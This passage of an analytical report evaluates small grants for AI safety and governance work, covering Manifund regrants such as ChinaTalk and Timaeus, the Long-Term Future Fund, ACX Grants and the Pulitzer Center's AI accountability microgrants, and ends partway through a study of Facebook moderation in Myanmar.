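On the other hand, applicants have to appeal to Gao's taste alone, and the scheme may stop whenever he gets busy. He will consider anything that interests him and could help advanced AI go well for humanity, so a governance researcher could apply, though the first ten grants are not very encouraging. Manifund's announcement doesn't name the grantees or describe any results.

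### ChinaTalk

Among the successes Manifund often cites, the grantee closest to governance is ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US-China relations. Its founder, Jordan Schneider, used to run it part-time on $35,000 a year while supporting himself mainly by consulting. In 2023, ChinaTalk asked for $150,000 in *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, including $85,000 to employ a full-time researcher on AI in China for a year. Joel Becker and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a total of about $38,000 between September 2023 and August 2024. Becker first offered only $10,000, but the total is nearly twice the microgrant ceiling. The money let Schneider spend less time on consulting but was far too little to hire the researcher as well.

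Before offering that $10,000, Becker questioned Schneider in public, called him, and then consulted two people he trusted, one of them a China expert who had once been mildly sceptical of Schneider. Becker found the proposal unfocused and largely ignored its specific plans. He also learned that Luke Muehlhauser, a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, was very enthusiastic about ChinaTalk but too busy to consider grants of that size. This is unusually good evidence of additionality, because it explains why a willing funder had not already paid.

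*What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), a review for Manifund, reports that ChinaTalk went on to publish articles on chip policy and a translated interview with the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, among other work. ChinaTalk was covering DeepSeek's rise well before January 2025, when the company surprised most of the West. By 2026 ChinaTalk had five full-time staff and further money from several funders, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

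Richardson also notes that ChinaTalk's subscribers rose from 26,000 to 51,000, but this is weak evidence that the grants helped, because ChinaTalk was probably growing about as fast before them. Schneider's application put audience growth over the previous year at 140 per cent, which would mean about 15,000 new subscribers, and the next 25,000 took nearly two years. The DeepSeek coverage is better evidence, since someone needed time to produce it, though it is not known whether any official acted on it. Becker later wrote that he had become "more bearish" about ChinaTalk but broadly stood by his reasoning, and offered another $5,000.

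### Five weeks of Robert Long's time

In October 2023 Becker gave $7,200 to Robert Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Long's proposal, *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, was to spend five weeks writing a research strategy and doing more empirical work. This work would matter to lawmakers and AI companies if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, though it isn't governance research in the strict sense.

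Becker based the grant on the number of hours he wanted to free up for Long. He estimated that Long was spending about 20 hours a week on media requests, job applications and fundraising, or 100 hours over five weeks. Becker rounded this up to 120 hours and paid $60 for each. Other donors brought the total to about $12,000.

More than a year later, Long reported that he had finished a paper with Ethan Perez of Anthropic on whether AI systems' statements about themselves could help show their moral status. The paper had led to a small research programme, and he called the grant "absolutely clutch". He did not mention the strategy document. About a year after the grant, Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 for evidence about its welfare.

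The grant probably led to the paper appearing sooner, but Long was already working on it when Becker made the offer. Becker wrote that Long did not, in some sense, need funding. Becker had been urging Long for months to focus on empirical research, and the grant may have helped mainly by making that advice easy to follow. If so, a funder who did not know Long might have achieved much less with the same $7,200.

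### A researcher known as H

The grant most clearly about governance was also by far the largest of the three. Manifund paid $87,543 for the first year of a computer science doctorate at a leading British university. The student, whom Manifund calls H, planned to study institutional and technical ways to give people fair access to safe AI systems. The sum covered £64,290 in fees, living costs and visa charges, converted to dollars, plus a 1 per cent currency fee. The grant was more than four times the microgrant ceiling. It is missing from the index of regrants, so it seems to have come from another donor who uses Manifund to make payments.

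H had already done policy research, including work with the UK government's technology department that informed its AI risk assessment efforts. H couldn't get a British student loan and had a deadline to confirm enrolment, so without the grant H may well have been unable to start the doctorate that year.

In November 2026 H marked the project as completed, without listing any papers. Few doctoral students publish much in their first year, so this is not a bad sign. But because Manifund withheld H's name, outsiders can't look for later work. Chen wrote that Manifund generally prefers to name people but that an exception was reasonable here. He raised the idea of charging 20 per cent for such grants instead of the usual 5, to cover the cost to Manifund of keeping a name private.

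### Did one grant pay for the whole programme?

Manifund's boldest claim is about a technical project. In August 2023, four regrantors gave Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues $143,000 for six months of work on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The team became a research group called Timaeus and raised much more from other funders. In June 2026 it announced it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

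Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) values the early grants as if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a return of 53 times. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund counts as its whole regranting budget to date. Manifund treats all donations in a year as a single funding round and assumes that each year's donors buy the same share of the project's impact.

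Manifund deserves some credit for comparing the gain with the cost of all its regrants, including the ones that failed. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

| Change | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|
| None (Manifund's calculation) | $7.6 million |
| Count only the guaranteed part of the grant to Resolution | $5.2 million |
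| Credit Timaeus with 10 per cent of Resolution instead of 20 | $3.8 million |
| Let later donors dilute the early donors' share | $3.9 million |
| Assume an even chance that Timaeus would have done as well without the regrants | $3.8 million |

Of the $160 million grant, $108 million is guaranteed. The other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. With that change alone, the programme roughly breaks even.

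The share of credit is a guess. Manifund thought about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, and used 20 per cent to be conservative. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as support for a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who did not come from Timaeus, and Manifund accepts that he may deserve much of the credit.

A more technical problem is that Manifund's calculation leaves out dilution. When a start-up sells new shares, the earlier investors own a smaller fraction of it. If donors had bought a fifth of Timaeus in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, of their original stake.

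The last row is about additionality. Manifund already shares the credit with the other funders of 2023, since it supplied only about a quarter of that year's money, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that those funders would have been enough without it. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its other funding anyway, and valued the regrants for letting the team start several months sooner and with more security. With all four changes, the $143,000 is worth about $660,000, which is an excellent return on one grant but only about an eighth of the programme's cost.

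The main problem, which better assumptions would not solve, is that the $160 million is what Coefficient Giving plans to spend, and nobody yet knows what the research will be worth. A start-up's investors eventually find out whether it makes money, but a non-profit can keep raising larger grants for years without a comparable test. If Resolution's research fails, the $160 million will have been a cost that the early donors helped to bring about.

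Early grants may also attract later money regardless of the quality of the work, an effect researchers have studied in science funding. Hoogland is "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public support played a significant role in winning later grants.

Manifund also chose its example, Timaeus, after seeing the results. Timaeus ended up as part of Coefficient Giving's largest ever AI safety grant, but among 201 projects, at least one was likely to look spectacular by some measure. Manifund's case would be more convincing if it had chosen a measure at the start and applied it to every project.

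The Timaeus example is of little help for governance research, even if Manifund's figure is correct, because the grants were for technical work and came to seven times the microgrant ceiling. Measuring success by later funding would also assign no value to a good policy brief that persuaded a ministry to drop a bad rule but never led to a larger grant for its author.

### The case for judging by hits

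Manifund argues that giving is hits-based, so a few successes can prove the value of the whole programme. It compares regrantors to investors who put small sums into very young companies, and expects people who decide alone to make more speculative grants than a committee would.

Manifund also thinks that starting projects sooner is valuable. It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research. If that is right, starting a safety project three months earlier could matter a great deal. The argument also applies to governance research, since a paper on a bill is of little use after the vote.

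The 2026 appeal lists seven grantees as successes, including Timaeus, Long and ChinaTalk. Of these, only Long and Neuronpedia received microgrants. Neuronpedia got $2,500 in July 2023 for what was then an idea for a game. It later turned to tools for studying the inside of AI models, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic use these tools. That is a remarkable result for $2,500, although several larger funders contributed later. Manifund is less excited about the $335,000 given to the testing organisation Apollo Research, because Apollo had already raised $2 million.

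A programme judged by its most successful grants needs careful accounts of them, but accounts written to raise money tend to become more flattering. For example, Gavin Leech compiled an overview of AI safety research in 2024 with a regrant from Manifund. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, written for people with at least $50,000 of their own to give, says that an $8,000 regrant led Coefficient Giving to "fund the rest". In Richardson's more detailed account, regrantors gave $9,000, Coefficient Giving (then still Open Philanthropy) gave $5,000 and other donors gave $12,000. Leech had planned a polished version for policy readers if he got more money, but it never appeared.

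Richardson's review is also more useful because it includes three grants that he considered poor fits for regranting. One was a governance grant of $100,000 from Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, to SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. Richardson worried that SaferAI was growing too fast for its fairly inexperienced leaders. Gleave replied that it was one of very few policy groups to gain any traction in the European Union, and that it could not take money from Open Philanthropy. This funding restriction makes the grant look like a better use of regranting than Richardson allowed.

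### When regrantors fund people they know

Regrantors often know about a promising project because they know the person behind it. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS before funding him, and Richardson praises the Timaeus grant because it let donors benefit from what Hubinger had learned in private. Becker disclosed that he had heard about Long's plans while sharing a house with him for a couple of months. Becker could have left the decision to colleagues if he had been on a committee.

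Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 of his regranting budget to a publication that the centre was launching. Richardson thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting, since a donor who wanted to support the centre could have given to it directly. Hendrycks objected to the example because the publication was only a couple of weeks old. He thought an earlier grant, for a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models, would have been a fairer one.

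At the 2023 launch, an anonymous commenter objected that Manifund had given a $50,000 budget to Rachel Weinberg, its own engineer, who is married to Chen. Chen answered that the two of them needed to make real grants to build a good website for regrantors. Manifund's team also said it had told its main donor in advance. Weinberg agreed that the decision looked bad but defended it. She was later one of the four people who backed Timaeus, a grant that Manifund is proud of.

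That argument was possible because the pages were public, so outsiders could see who had the money, complain about it and get an answer. This also put some pressure on regrantors to disclose their connections. In a note on one Manifund proposal, Kidd listed several of his roles in AI safety organisations and said he had paid only part of the cost, to leave room for other donors and to reduce his conflict of interest.

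But readers normally see a disclosure only after the regrantor has decided, and they can't see whom the regrantor privately considered and passed over. Some of the most useful questions also go unanswered in public. Becker asked Schneider which policy changes or career moves ChinaTalk might have caused, and Schneider replied that he was not comfortable answering many of the questions in a public setting.

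Grants may also become more concentrated among people who know each other. Manifund's list of people it wants as regrantors in 2026 includes Hoogland, Long and Schneider, who could then fund the friends and colleagues of those who once funded them. They may well be good regrantors, but Manifund could ask a second regrantor, with no ties to the grantee, to approve any grant where the first discloses a close connection. This need not take long, since Timaeus found four backers within a month.

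## The Long-Term Future Fund and ACX Grants: what happened to past grantees

The Long-Term Future Fund and ACX Grants have both relied on small groups of managers or advisers, whereas a single regrantor can decide a grant on Manifund. Most of their grants are above the microgrant ceiling, but people have reviewed whole batches of them, including the failures, and published the results. BlueDot and Cosmos have not done this for their own grants.

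The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a set of charitable funds linked to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how people can do the most good. It paid for work that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, which in recent years mostly meant reducing risks from AI. EA Funds says the Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each.

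### One manager, a score and a threshold

From 2021, people could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund at any time. The chair passed each application to one of the fund's managers, who investigated it and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if the average score was above a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by the time the fund explained this to donors in 2023.

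The managers generally spent three to ten hours a week on the fund, alongside other jobs. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal, who had chaired the fund since 2021, wrote that only one manager now looked at most applications, with Bergal as a second reviewer. She felt that a "lively epistemic forum" had turned into a "solitary grantmaking machine". The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023.

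In practice, then, the fund often worked like regranting with a supervisor. It did keep the useful committee practice of recusing members with conflicts of interest. In 2021 it gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of AI alignment research with Evan Hubinger, one of the fund's managers. Hubinger took no part in the vote or the final discussion, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021). On Manifund, Hubinger could decide on his own to fund someone he had mentored.

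The fund often offered new grantees about 70 per cent of what they could earn in industry, which explains why so many of its grants were larger than microgrants. At that rate, $20,000 would cover less than four months for someone who could earn $90,000 a year.

The fund published invented but typical examples of grants to show donors what their money would support. One was $2,500 for a researcher with legal training to spend two weeks on a paper about antitrust law and cooperation on AI safety. The fund listed this among the grants it would make at a threshold of 2.5 but might not make at 2.9. So a short governance paper could be a borderline case even at less than a tenth of the fund's average grant.

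The managers also used to publish their reasons for making grants. In the report on late 2021 by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, Adam Gleave explained a grant of $4,800 to Anson Ho, a recent physics graduate, for three months of work on how suddenly AI might advance. Gleave thought earlier studies of the question were shallow. Ho was new to AI strategy but had a first-class degree, had taken an AI safety course and would work with a researcher at Stanford. In the same report, Bergal explained a grant of nearly $100,000 to Noemi Dreksler for two years of surveys on AI governance and forecasting. She hoped a specialist would become efficient enough for other researchers to commission surveys cheaply.

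Reasons like these are useful for follow-up because they contain predictions that anyone could later check, such as whether Dreksler's surveys had become cheap to order. But Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports when the number of applications grew, and she let grantees opt out of public reporting. She thought that making more good grants was worth the loss of transparency. Most later grants are described in a single line.

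### Sixteen months of grants

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million from January 2022 to April 2023, an average of about $37,000. It accepted 37.4 per cent of all applications, or 50.0 per cent excluding desk rejections, which are refusals without a full assessment. These rates imply that the managers desk-rejected about a quarter of all applications.

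The median response time was 29 days, about the same as Cosmos's four weeks. But the mean, measured over a longer period, was 54 days, so some people waited far longer than most. The fund apologised to one applicant, who wrote in the discussion of the report that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and heard nothing.

An application's chances depended on its timing as well as its quality. Money for this kind of work became scarce after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors, collapsed in November 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund then raised its threshold for funding and estimated that 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met it.

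Going by their one-line descriptions, 22 of the listed grants were for AI governance or policy. These grants total about $776,000, or 6 per cent of the money. The Centre for the Governance of AI received more than half of the governance and policy funding. Sixteen of the 22 were microgrants, averaging about $8,200. About seven of the sixteen paid for training or a career change, such as $2,732 for an online course in public policy. A few paid for other things, such as a hub for sharing documents, and six paid for specific research projects. Three of the six research grantees are anonymous, including one who received $1,200 for 40 hours of work to finish a paper on governing AI through computing power.

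The other three are named:

| Grantee | Amount | Decision | Planned research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rory Gillis | $2,000 | May 2022 | A map and first assessment of research on what ideal AI governance would look like |
| John Bridge | $3,000 | May 2022 | Whether the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise to share extreme profits, could work internationally |
| Sage Bergerson | $2,500 | April 2023 | A joint paper on the effects of access to computing power, over five months part-time |

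These should be among the easiest grants to follow up, because each was for a single piece of work that either appeared or did not. But the payout report gives the purpose of each grant without recording the outcome. A donor who wants to know whether Bergerson's paper came out, and whether anyone used it, has to search for it by name, which is impossible for the anonymous paper on computing power. The fund could have solved most of this by adding a link to each line a year later.

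A further 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish a report on their grants. One of the fund's staff suspected that some people early in their careers did not want a small grant to tie them publicly to effective altruism. Someone who hopes to work in government could reasonably have that worry, so governance grants may be especially likely to go unreported.

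### Sempere's check of 23 grants

The most systematic public follow-up of the fund's grants came from an outsider, the researcher and forecaster Nuño Sempere. In 2021 he looked up everyone who had received a grant in the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, all of whom had had at least two years to produce something. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* describes his deliberately quick method. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google and on two forums where people in the field publish, then judged how the project had gone.

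Of the 28 grants, Sempere left out five, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and put the other 23 into five categories. The averages in the last column are calculated from his figures.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,800 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,500 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
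| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,900 |

Eleven grants did at least as well as expected. Whether that is a good result depends mainly on the grants Sempere could not judge, which were the largest on average.

| Treatment of the missing grants | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
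| Leave out the six with very little information | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| Count those six as failures | 11 of 23 (48%) | 41% |
| Count the five conflict-of-interest grants as failures too | 11 of 28 (39%) | 33% |
| Count all eleven as successes | 22 of 28 (79%) | 81% |

Sempere reported "a 30 to 40% success rate" without explaining the figure. By number of grants, only the harshest treatment gives a result in that range. By money, the second and third rows give results close to the two ends of the range, so he may have been measuring by dollars. Either way, his figure is at the low end of what his data support.

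It is probably too pessimistic. Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up with some of the quiet grantees, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The first row, which assumes that the missing grants did as well as the rest, is probably too generous, because people who have done well usually have a reason to put it online. A true rate of about 50 to 60 per cent seems most likely, though with so few grants, two or three different verdicts would change it noticeably.

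The verdicts also depend on what Sempere expected. He published two of them in detail. Robert Miles had received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and their average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the viewers went on to do anything. The other grant, of $50,000, kept a community centre in Moscow open until it could support itself. Sempere rated it as successful as expected, relying largely on its organiser's account because he couldn't read the centre's Russian website.

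He showed the other evaluations to some of the fund's managers but did not publish them, because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk and failed. This is fair to the grantees, especially as he might have been wrong about some of them, but nobody else can check his grading or see how any governance projects among the 23 did.

Sempere noticed that people who had already done similar work tended to succeed. A funder could raise its success rate by choosing only such people, but it would do little for newcomers, and some of those it chose would have carried on without the money. He also thought that a modest success rate might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. But his categories don't show how big the successes were, so they can't show whether the level of risk was right.

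### The video game

Three years later the fund still had no routine way of publishing results. In *Review of Past Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nicolae (2024) complained about a $100,000 grant from July 2022. The money was for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Nearly two years later, Nicolae could find no trace of the game. Nicolae claimed to have found many worse cases, including independent researchers with no published papers, but did not name them, and called for a thorough evaluation of seven years of grants.

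The manager who had assessed the grant replied that it looked bad in retrospect and that he probably wouldn't make it again. He added that most early-stage projects fail, and that $100,000 buys only a few months of a good software engineer's time at market rates. He wrote that donors who wanted the rigour of global health charity evaluations should not give to the fund, because nobody can offer that for work on the long-term future. He is right that nobody can measure the effect of such work precisely, but Nicolae's main question was whether the game existed, which a funder can check by email.

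The fund knew more than it published. According to another staff member who replied to *Review of Past Grants*, grantees sent progress reports every six months, and managers used these when the same people applied again. A manager had defended this approach years earlier, saying that the managers had no time for more, that many grantees would reapply, and that people would assess old grants more carefully when a new decision depended on it.

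Reviewing earlier grants when a grantee reapplies can work well for people who stay in the field, and is probably more useful than a tick-box form. Alexander Turner, an AI alignment researcher, received several grants between 2019 and 2023. When he applied for another $220,000, Oliver Habryka reviewed the earlier ones. Habryka had never been very excited by Turner's choice of topics, but he concluded that these were probably among the best grants the fund had made in recent years, partly because Turner had proved him at least partly wrong.

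However, someone whose project failed, or who left the field, has much less reason to apply again. So does someone who took $3,000 to write one paper and then got a job in a ministry. Funders who follow up through new applications will therefore miss many failures and some of the best results of governance microgrants.

Other people in the discussion suggested improvements, such as emailing every grantee a form that quoted their original plan and asked how it had gone, then checking a random sample of the answers. Another suggestion was to spend 2 per cent of the grant budget on an outside evaluator. At the fund's rate of spending in 2022 and early 2023, that would have been about $180,000 a year, which seems more than enough. Staff also discussed paying in stages, which they had not done for the game. Agreeing on the conditions could double the time it took to assess an application, so staged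 payment makes little sense for a microgrant.

The managers agreed with more of the criticism than the tone of the argument suggests. One of them was "quite sad" about the lack of public retrospectives and said writing better ones would be among his first priorities if he had more time. In 2023 the fund had told donors that it was working with outside groups to evaluate its grants, particularly those that paid people to learn new skills.

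### The fund closes

In August 2026, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced that they were stepping back and closing the fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* gives several reasons. Far more funders now support AI safety than in 2017, and the managers had other work that they considered more valuable. Some of the grants they liked best, including grants to individuals and for work close to policy and advocacy, had also caused legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, found that these difficulties were affecting what he was willing to consider.

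This matters for governance microgrants, which usually go to individuals and often fund work close to policy. A charity has to do much of the same legal work for a $3,000 grant as for a $300,000 one, and may decide that the smaller grant is not worth the effort.

About $3.7 million was left. Three-quarters of it is going to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, where several donors share the costs of the projects they like. The rest is seed money for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which covers technical AI safety and AI governance and has a full-time head. Its grants will typically be below $150,000. It is particularly interested in making first grants of around $25,000, which it says many institutions do not offer.

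The new fund plans to publish quarterly reports on its grants, their impact and its response times, and promised the first before the end of 2026. If it publishes them as planned, outsiders will not have to rely on volunteers like Sempere for this information.

### ACX Grants

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has run ACX Grants since 2021. The programme covers almost anything he thinks might do good, from mosquito-killing drones to land taxes. Volunteers who know each field assess the shortlist and help him choose the grantees, and Manifund handles the payments. Habryka was one of the AI advisers in 2025.

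That year Alexander received 654 applications and funded 42, an acceptance rate of 6.4 per cent, about a sixth of the Long-Term Future Fund's. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) describes 39 of the grants. Eleven of those were for $20,000 or less, and the median grant was $45,000. Alexander admitted that he had turned down some good ideas because he couldn't assess them deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them, a problem that presumably affects any funder who covers so many subjects.

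Only two of the 39 were clearly about AI policy. One gave $30,000 to Bengusu Ozcan's team at the Center for Future Generations, which presents scenarios of very advanced AI to policymakers in the European Union. The other gave $65,000 to an Australian group that Alexander had supported since his first round.

### From a blog comment to the Australian Senate

Nathan Ashby was a veteran lobbyist in Australia who often commented on Alexander's blog. In the 2021 round, Alexander gave him a grant to see whether he could start an organisation there to lobby on biosecurity and threats to human survival. After some difficulties and a change of name and leadership, the project became Good Ancestors, now run by Greg Sadler. It received a second grant in 2024, for work on AI, and the $65,000 grant in 2025.

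With the help of the second grant, Good Ancestors gave evidence on AI safety to an Australian Senate inquiry, where Google, Microsoft and Facebook also appeared. It was the only non-profit to give oral evidence, according to its own account in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*. It also advised the government on subjects such as consumer law and automated decisions, and was preparing to tell voters where the parties stood on AI safety.

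Testimony is a real output that a small grant could plausibly make possible. A company like Google has staff to prepare for such a hearing, while a new non-profit needs funding for the weeks of reading and drafting. If the senators would otherwise have heard only from companies, the grant also changed the evidence they heard.

Alexander went further, crediting Good Ancestors with getting the Australian government to sign an international declaration on AI safety and to work with organisations concerned about catastrophic risks. He thought this alone went a substantial way towards paying back the cost of all his grants, then about $3 million. In the same post, he estimated that the group had moved the Australian government's attention to the most serious AI risks from a 50th-percentile outcome to a 60th.

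That seems too generous given the evidence he presents. Governments usually sign such declarations in large groups after diplomatic talks, so it is hard to say what one small organisation added. Alexander also doesn't explain how he arrived at the ten percentiles. A more cautious conclusion is that his first grant helped to start an organisation that still exists four years later and has access to parliament, which is a good result for an exploratory grant. Because Good Ancestors is mainly an advocacy group, its success is stronger evidence for funding policy work than for funding research.

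### Other people who ended up in AI policy

Two other grantees moved into policy after their original plans failed. One, whom Alexander calls S, received a grant to advance a political career, lost the election and now works on AI policy at a well-regarded think tank. The other, who had planned to teach forecasting to EU policymakers, joined an EU think tank with the same aim and had been running workshops for officials for two months.

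In both cases the grant may have helped a capable person stay near politics long enough to find a better job, or the person might have found it anyway. Alexander does not name either of them, so outsiders can't look at their work and judge. A funder that asked only whether the grantees had done what their applications promised would have recorded both projects as failures.

Alexander also supported a fellowship for journalists who cover AI. He had received no update, but according to the fellowship's website, its first class of seven had finished and a second was under way. He couldn't find the particular programme he had paid for.

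### Seventeen grantees who did not reply

Alexander asked his first group of grantees for news after one year and again after three, and his second group after one. The second set of replies, published in 2025, covers 73 grants. By a count of his entries, 17 grantees, or 23 per cent, sent no update. These were 13 of the 40 funded more than three years before and four of the 33 in the newer group. Alexander had little or nothing that he was free to share about another four.

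Some of the 17 probably never saw the request, because many grantees told Alexander that it had gone to their spam folders. He searched for most of them and found public traces of at least nine. One of the grantees that did not reply, the Good Science Project, lobbies for reform of American science funding, and he listed it among his most impressive results. In two cases he found nothing, and both grants were for political work: a guide to achieving political change, and a campaign to repeal an agreement between American states on runaway children.

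Grantees who don't answer a funder's emails have still probably done worse on average than those who do. Alexander noticed that his most successful grantees tended to reply very quickly. If that is right, an average based only on replies will overstate how well grantees did.

A funder can also overlook a public success. Alexander had funded a project to replicate new psychology experiments. He tries to follow its founder's work, but he missed that the project had been running for years, had attracted press coverage and had completed eleven replications. He found out only because he asked for an update.

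Alexander's list and the Long-Term Future Fund's also overlap, so adding them together would count some grantees twice. Both funders count the prediction-market company Manifold among their best grants. Alexander initially gave it about $20,000, and the fund gave its founders $200,000 in February 2022. Linchuan Zhang, who recommended the larger grant, wrote in 2023 that he had become more confused about its total value. Luca De Leo also got help from both funders, including $14,000 from the fund to study AI safety. He now runs an AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires, and each funder could fairly claim some of the credit. He is, however, one of the 17 who sent Alexander no update.

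### What Alexander could not measure

Even when a grantee replied in full, Alexander could be unsure what his grant had achieved. One grantee surveyed public attitudes to medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and published a paper in a scientific journal. The project went to plan and Alexander thought the paper was great, but he asked, "Will this paper change anyone's mind?" He assumed it would help, mainly because he trusted the organisation behind it. A funder would face the same question about a good AI governance paper, such as one on how to license AI models.

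Lobbying groups impressed him most, but he distrusted that impression too. Lobbyists may be better than scientists at making their work sound successful, and politicians like to make visitors feel heard. Other grant-makers had told him about a lobbying group that looked excellent but might be doing harm by taking attention away from better groups.

A campaign's prospects can also change quickly. In the update post, Alexander counted a bill to reward kidney donors among his grantees' main achievements, and its chance of passing was 45 per cent on prediction markets. When he announced the 2025 grants, he reported that the markets' estimate of its chance of passing that year was 25 per cent. The bill had gained sponsors in the meantime, so the campaigners may not have made any mistakes.

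He was disappointed that people with strong credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups, because he suspected such people needed him less. His best example was an animal-welfare group led by a former Google engineer, which did excellent work and still seemed to need more funding, although it already had money from Open Philanthropy. Sempere's finding about experienced grantees raises the same tension.

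Alexander did attempt an overall valuation. He estimated that companies that had started with his grants were worth about $50 million, of which an investor at that stage would typically own 5 per cent, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be companies, so if the rest did equally well for the world, they were worth another $10 million. The total is well above the $3 million cost of the grants. But much of the start-up value came from one successful company, and the comparison between charities and start-ups is as doubtful here as in Manifund's valuation of Timaeus. Alexander was more cautious than Manifund, calling his figure a sanity check and writing that it was still not obvious that he should continue. He decided to run the 2025 round anyway, and expected to open the next one in late 2026 or early 2027.

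## Small grants for AI governance work in Africa, Latin America and Asia

The Long-Term Future Fund and ACX Grants often funded individuals, typically with tens of thousands of dollars each. Funders that concentrate on Africa, Latin America and Asia tend to give less, and mostly to registered organisations and university staff. Most of their grantees study systems that already affect people around them, such as the software that removes Nepali video-makers' posts or helps set Indonesian drivers' pay. Few study whether very advanced AI could escape human control.

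### Four thousand dollars and three reports

The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports journalism, invited applications for AI accountability microgrants in August 2025. The call, *Microgrants*, limited grants to $4,000 and seven months. The centre pays the lead applicant once a funding agreement is in place.

Applicants filled in an online form and had to supply:

- CVs and letters of recommendation
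- evidence of past projects with other organisations, and of the capacity to manage a grant from abroad
- a clear target audience and a plan for assessing the results
- the short-term and long-term results they expected

In return, grantees owed the centre:

- a financial report with a final budget
- a narrative report with figures, descriptions and evidence of results
- a blog post about the project for the centre's website

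Three reports are a lot of paperwork for $4,000. BlueDot asks for one short completion report on a grant almost five times as large. The blog post is probably the least work of the three, and it is the only one outsiders are sure to see.

The centre planned to announce its choices on 3 October, less than five weeks after the deadline, which is quick enough to count as a fast grant. It named the winners publicly on 1 December. Pulitzer Center (2025) reports 13 awards from 160 applications, or 8 per cent, so 147 applicants spent hours on the form without receiving a grant. The grants totalled at most $52,000.

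Each project also had to make central use of at least one story from the centre's AI Accountability Network, which supports reporters who investigate AI. This gives small groups some ready-made evidence but limits them to subjects journalists have already covered. Someone who wanted to compare how African parliaments draft AI laws, for example, would first have to find a relevant story.

SOMOS Civic Lab, a grantee working in Mexico and Brazil, had planned to use the Pulitzer Center's stories as reading material. It reports in the centre's *AI Accountability From the Ground Up* (2026) that inviting fact-checkers and other specialists to teach their methods worked better. It also found little Spanish-language reporting on AI accountability, so the rule probably makes things harder for people who don't work in English.

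The 13 projects include much more training and outreach than research:

| Main activity | Projects |
|---|---|
| Gathering new evidence | Facebook moderation in Myanmar; content moderation in Nepal; court cases on AI and elections in Argentina |
| Collecting or explaining information | An online library on data centres in Mexico; a booklet on contesting automated decisions in Brazil |
| Training, workshops and art | The other eight, including training for Indonesian litigators and an illustrated magazine in Nigeria |

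The categories overlap. A Zambian media group, for example, planned to document AI surveillance as well as run workshops on it. The centre set up the programme to get more people to use its reporting, so it presumably wanted a mix like this. But only about a quarter of the grants went to projects that mainly gather new evidence, which matters to a donor who wants to fund research.

### Testing Facebook in Myanmar

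Human Rights Myanmar has achieved the most with its grant. In *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), it tested how well Facebook removes hate speech in Myanmar, where online hatred contributed to the 2017 atrocities against the Rohingya minority. From August 2025 to July 2026, the group looked for public posts that attacked people for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. It kept only those serious enough for international law to allow or require restrictions. It found 612 such posts on three platforms and analysed the 232 on Facebook.

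The group watched each post for a month without intervening. It then used ordinary accounts with no visible link to the organisation to report the posts that were still online, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

| Stage | Posts removed | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | | 232 |
| After a month of watching | 132 | 100 |
| After the group's reports | 3 | 97 |
| After its appeals | 13 | 84 |

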